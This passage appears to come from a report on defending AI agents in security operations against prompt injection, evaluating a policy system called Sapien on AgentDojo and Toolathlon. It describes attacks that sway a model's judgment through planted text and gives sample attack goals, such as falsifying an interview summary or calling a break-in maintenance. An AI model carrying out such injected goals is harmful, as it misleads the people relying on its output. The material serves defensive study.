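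### Conditions that a model judges

Code can't check some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, so Sapien's policies can ask a language model a yes-or-no question instead. The model receives only the values it needs to answer. These optional model checks aren't deterministic, and text planted in those values can cause a wrong answer.

A wrong "yes" from the model does limited damage, because the call must still satisfy all the other conditions. Suppose a SOC's policy lets an agent isolate only WS-101, and only if a model rates the evidence as strong enough. An attacker who manipulates the model's answer could get WS-101 isolated, but no other machine. A wrong "no" could be worse for the SOC, because the attacker's text might cause the model to rate the evidence against a compromised machine as weak, and the software would then refuse to isolate it. The software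 should refer such refusals to a person.

### Sapien against a fully hijacked agent

Most tests of injection measure how often the model obeys the planted text. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely and that every yes-or-no question would get the answer the attacker wanted. They then asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Their results can't be compared directly with the AgentDojo figures for FORGE or Progent, but they show how much protection the policy provides when the model provides none.

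They used Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and the same model acted as the agent and wrote the policy. Besides AgentDojo, they used Toolathlon, a collection of longer tasks in realistic software with more than 600 tools. Toolathlon has no attacks, so they wrote attack goals that needed only the tools and data in the user's task. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each kind of policy ruled out.

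| Attacks | List of allowed tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 83–87 | 93–95 |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32 | 65 |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, four models | 23–35 | 63–85 |

Toolathlon is closer to SOC work because an attacker who wants an agent to isolate the wrong machine needs only the tool the agent already has. Sapien ruled out about twice as many of these attacks as a list of tools did, but it still allowed a third on the full set.

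Of the attacks that got past Sapien, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of content, usually text the agent was supposed to write. One attack goal on Toolathlon was to change a candidate's rejection to a "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. A triage report that describes a break-in as maintenance does the same kind of harm. In both cases, the agent writes the right file at the right time, but the contents are false. The other 16% on Toolathlon succeeded because the policy was looser than it needed to be. It often named the right GitHub repository or folder but not the exact file, a smaller version of the mistake in Mandiant's test.

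Sapien might not have stopped that test either. Tiffany and colleagues assume that the request comes from a genuine user, and Sapien doesn't check whether the request is harmless. If Mandiant's testers gave their instructions as ordinary users of the assistant, the policy-writing model would have based its policy on a request to copy the repositories to the testers' account, and might well have permitted it. A company needs fixed rules about where its code can be sent that apply regardless of who makes the request.

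Agents completed nearly as many legitimate tasks with Sapien as without it. They completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, depending on the model, and their completion rate on the full Toolathlon set fell by less than 4 percentage points. But on AgentDojo, agents failed 11 of the 20 tasks in which Sapien refused a call, often because the refused call would have finished the task. In a SOC, the refused call might be one to isolate a machine during an attack.

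The main drawback is the added time. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds, including 148 to write the policy, compared with 548 without a policy. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took between 43 and 100 seconds, which was most of the total. This delay matters little in an hour-long investigation, but it could double the time an agent needs to triage a simple alert. Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing policy templates for similar tasks. This should suit a SOC, which sees the same kinds of alert every day, and its engineers could check each template before any agent used it.
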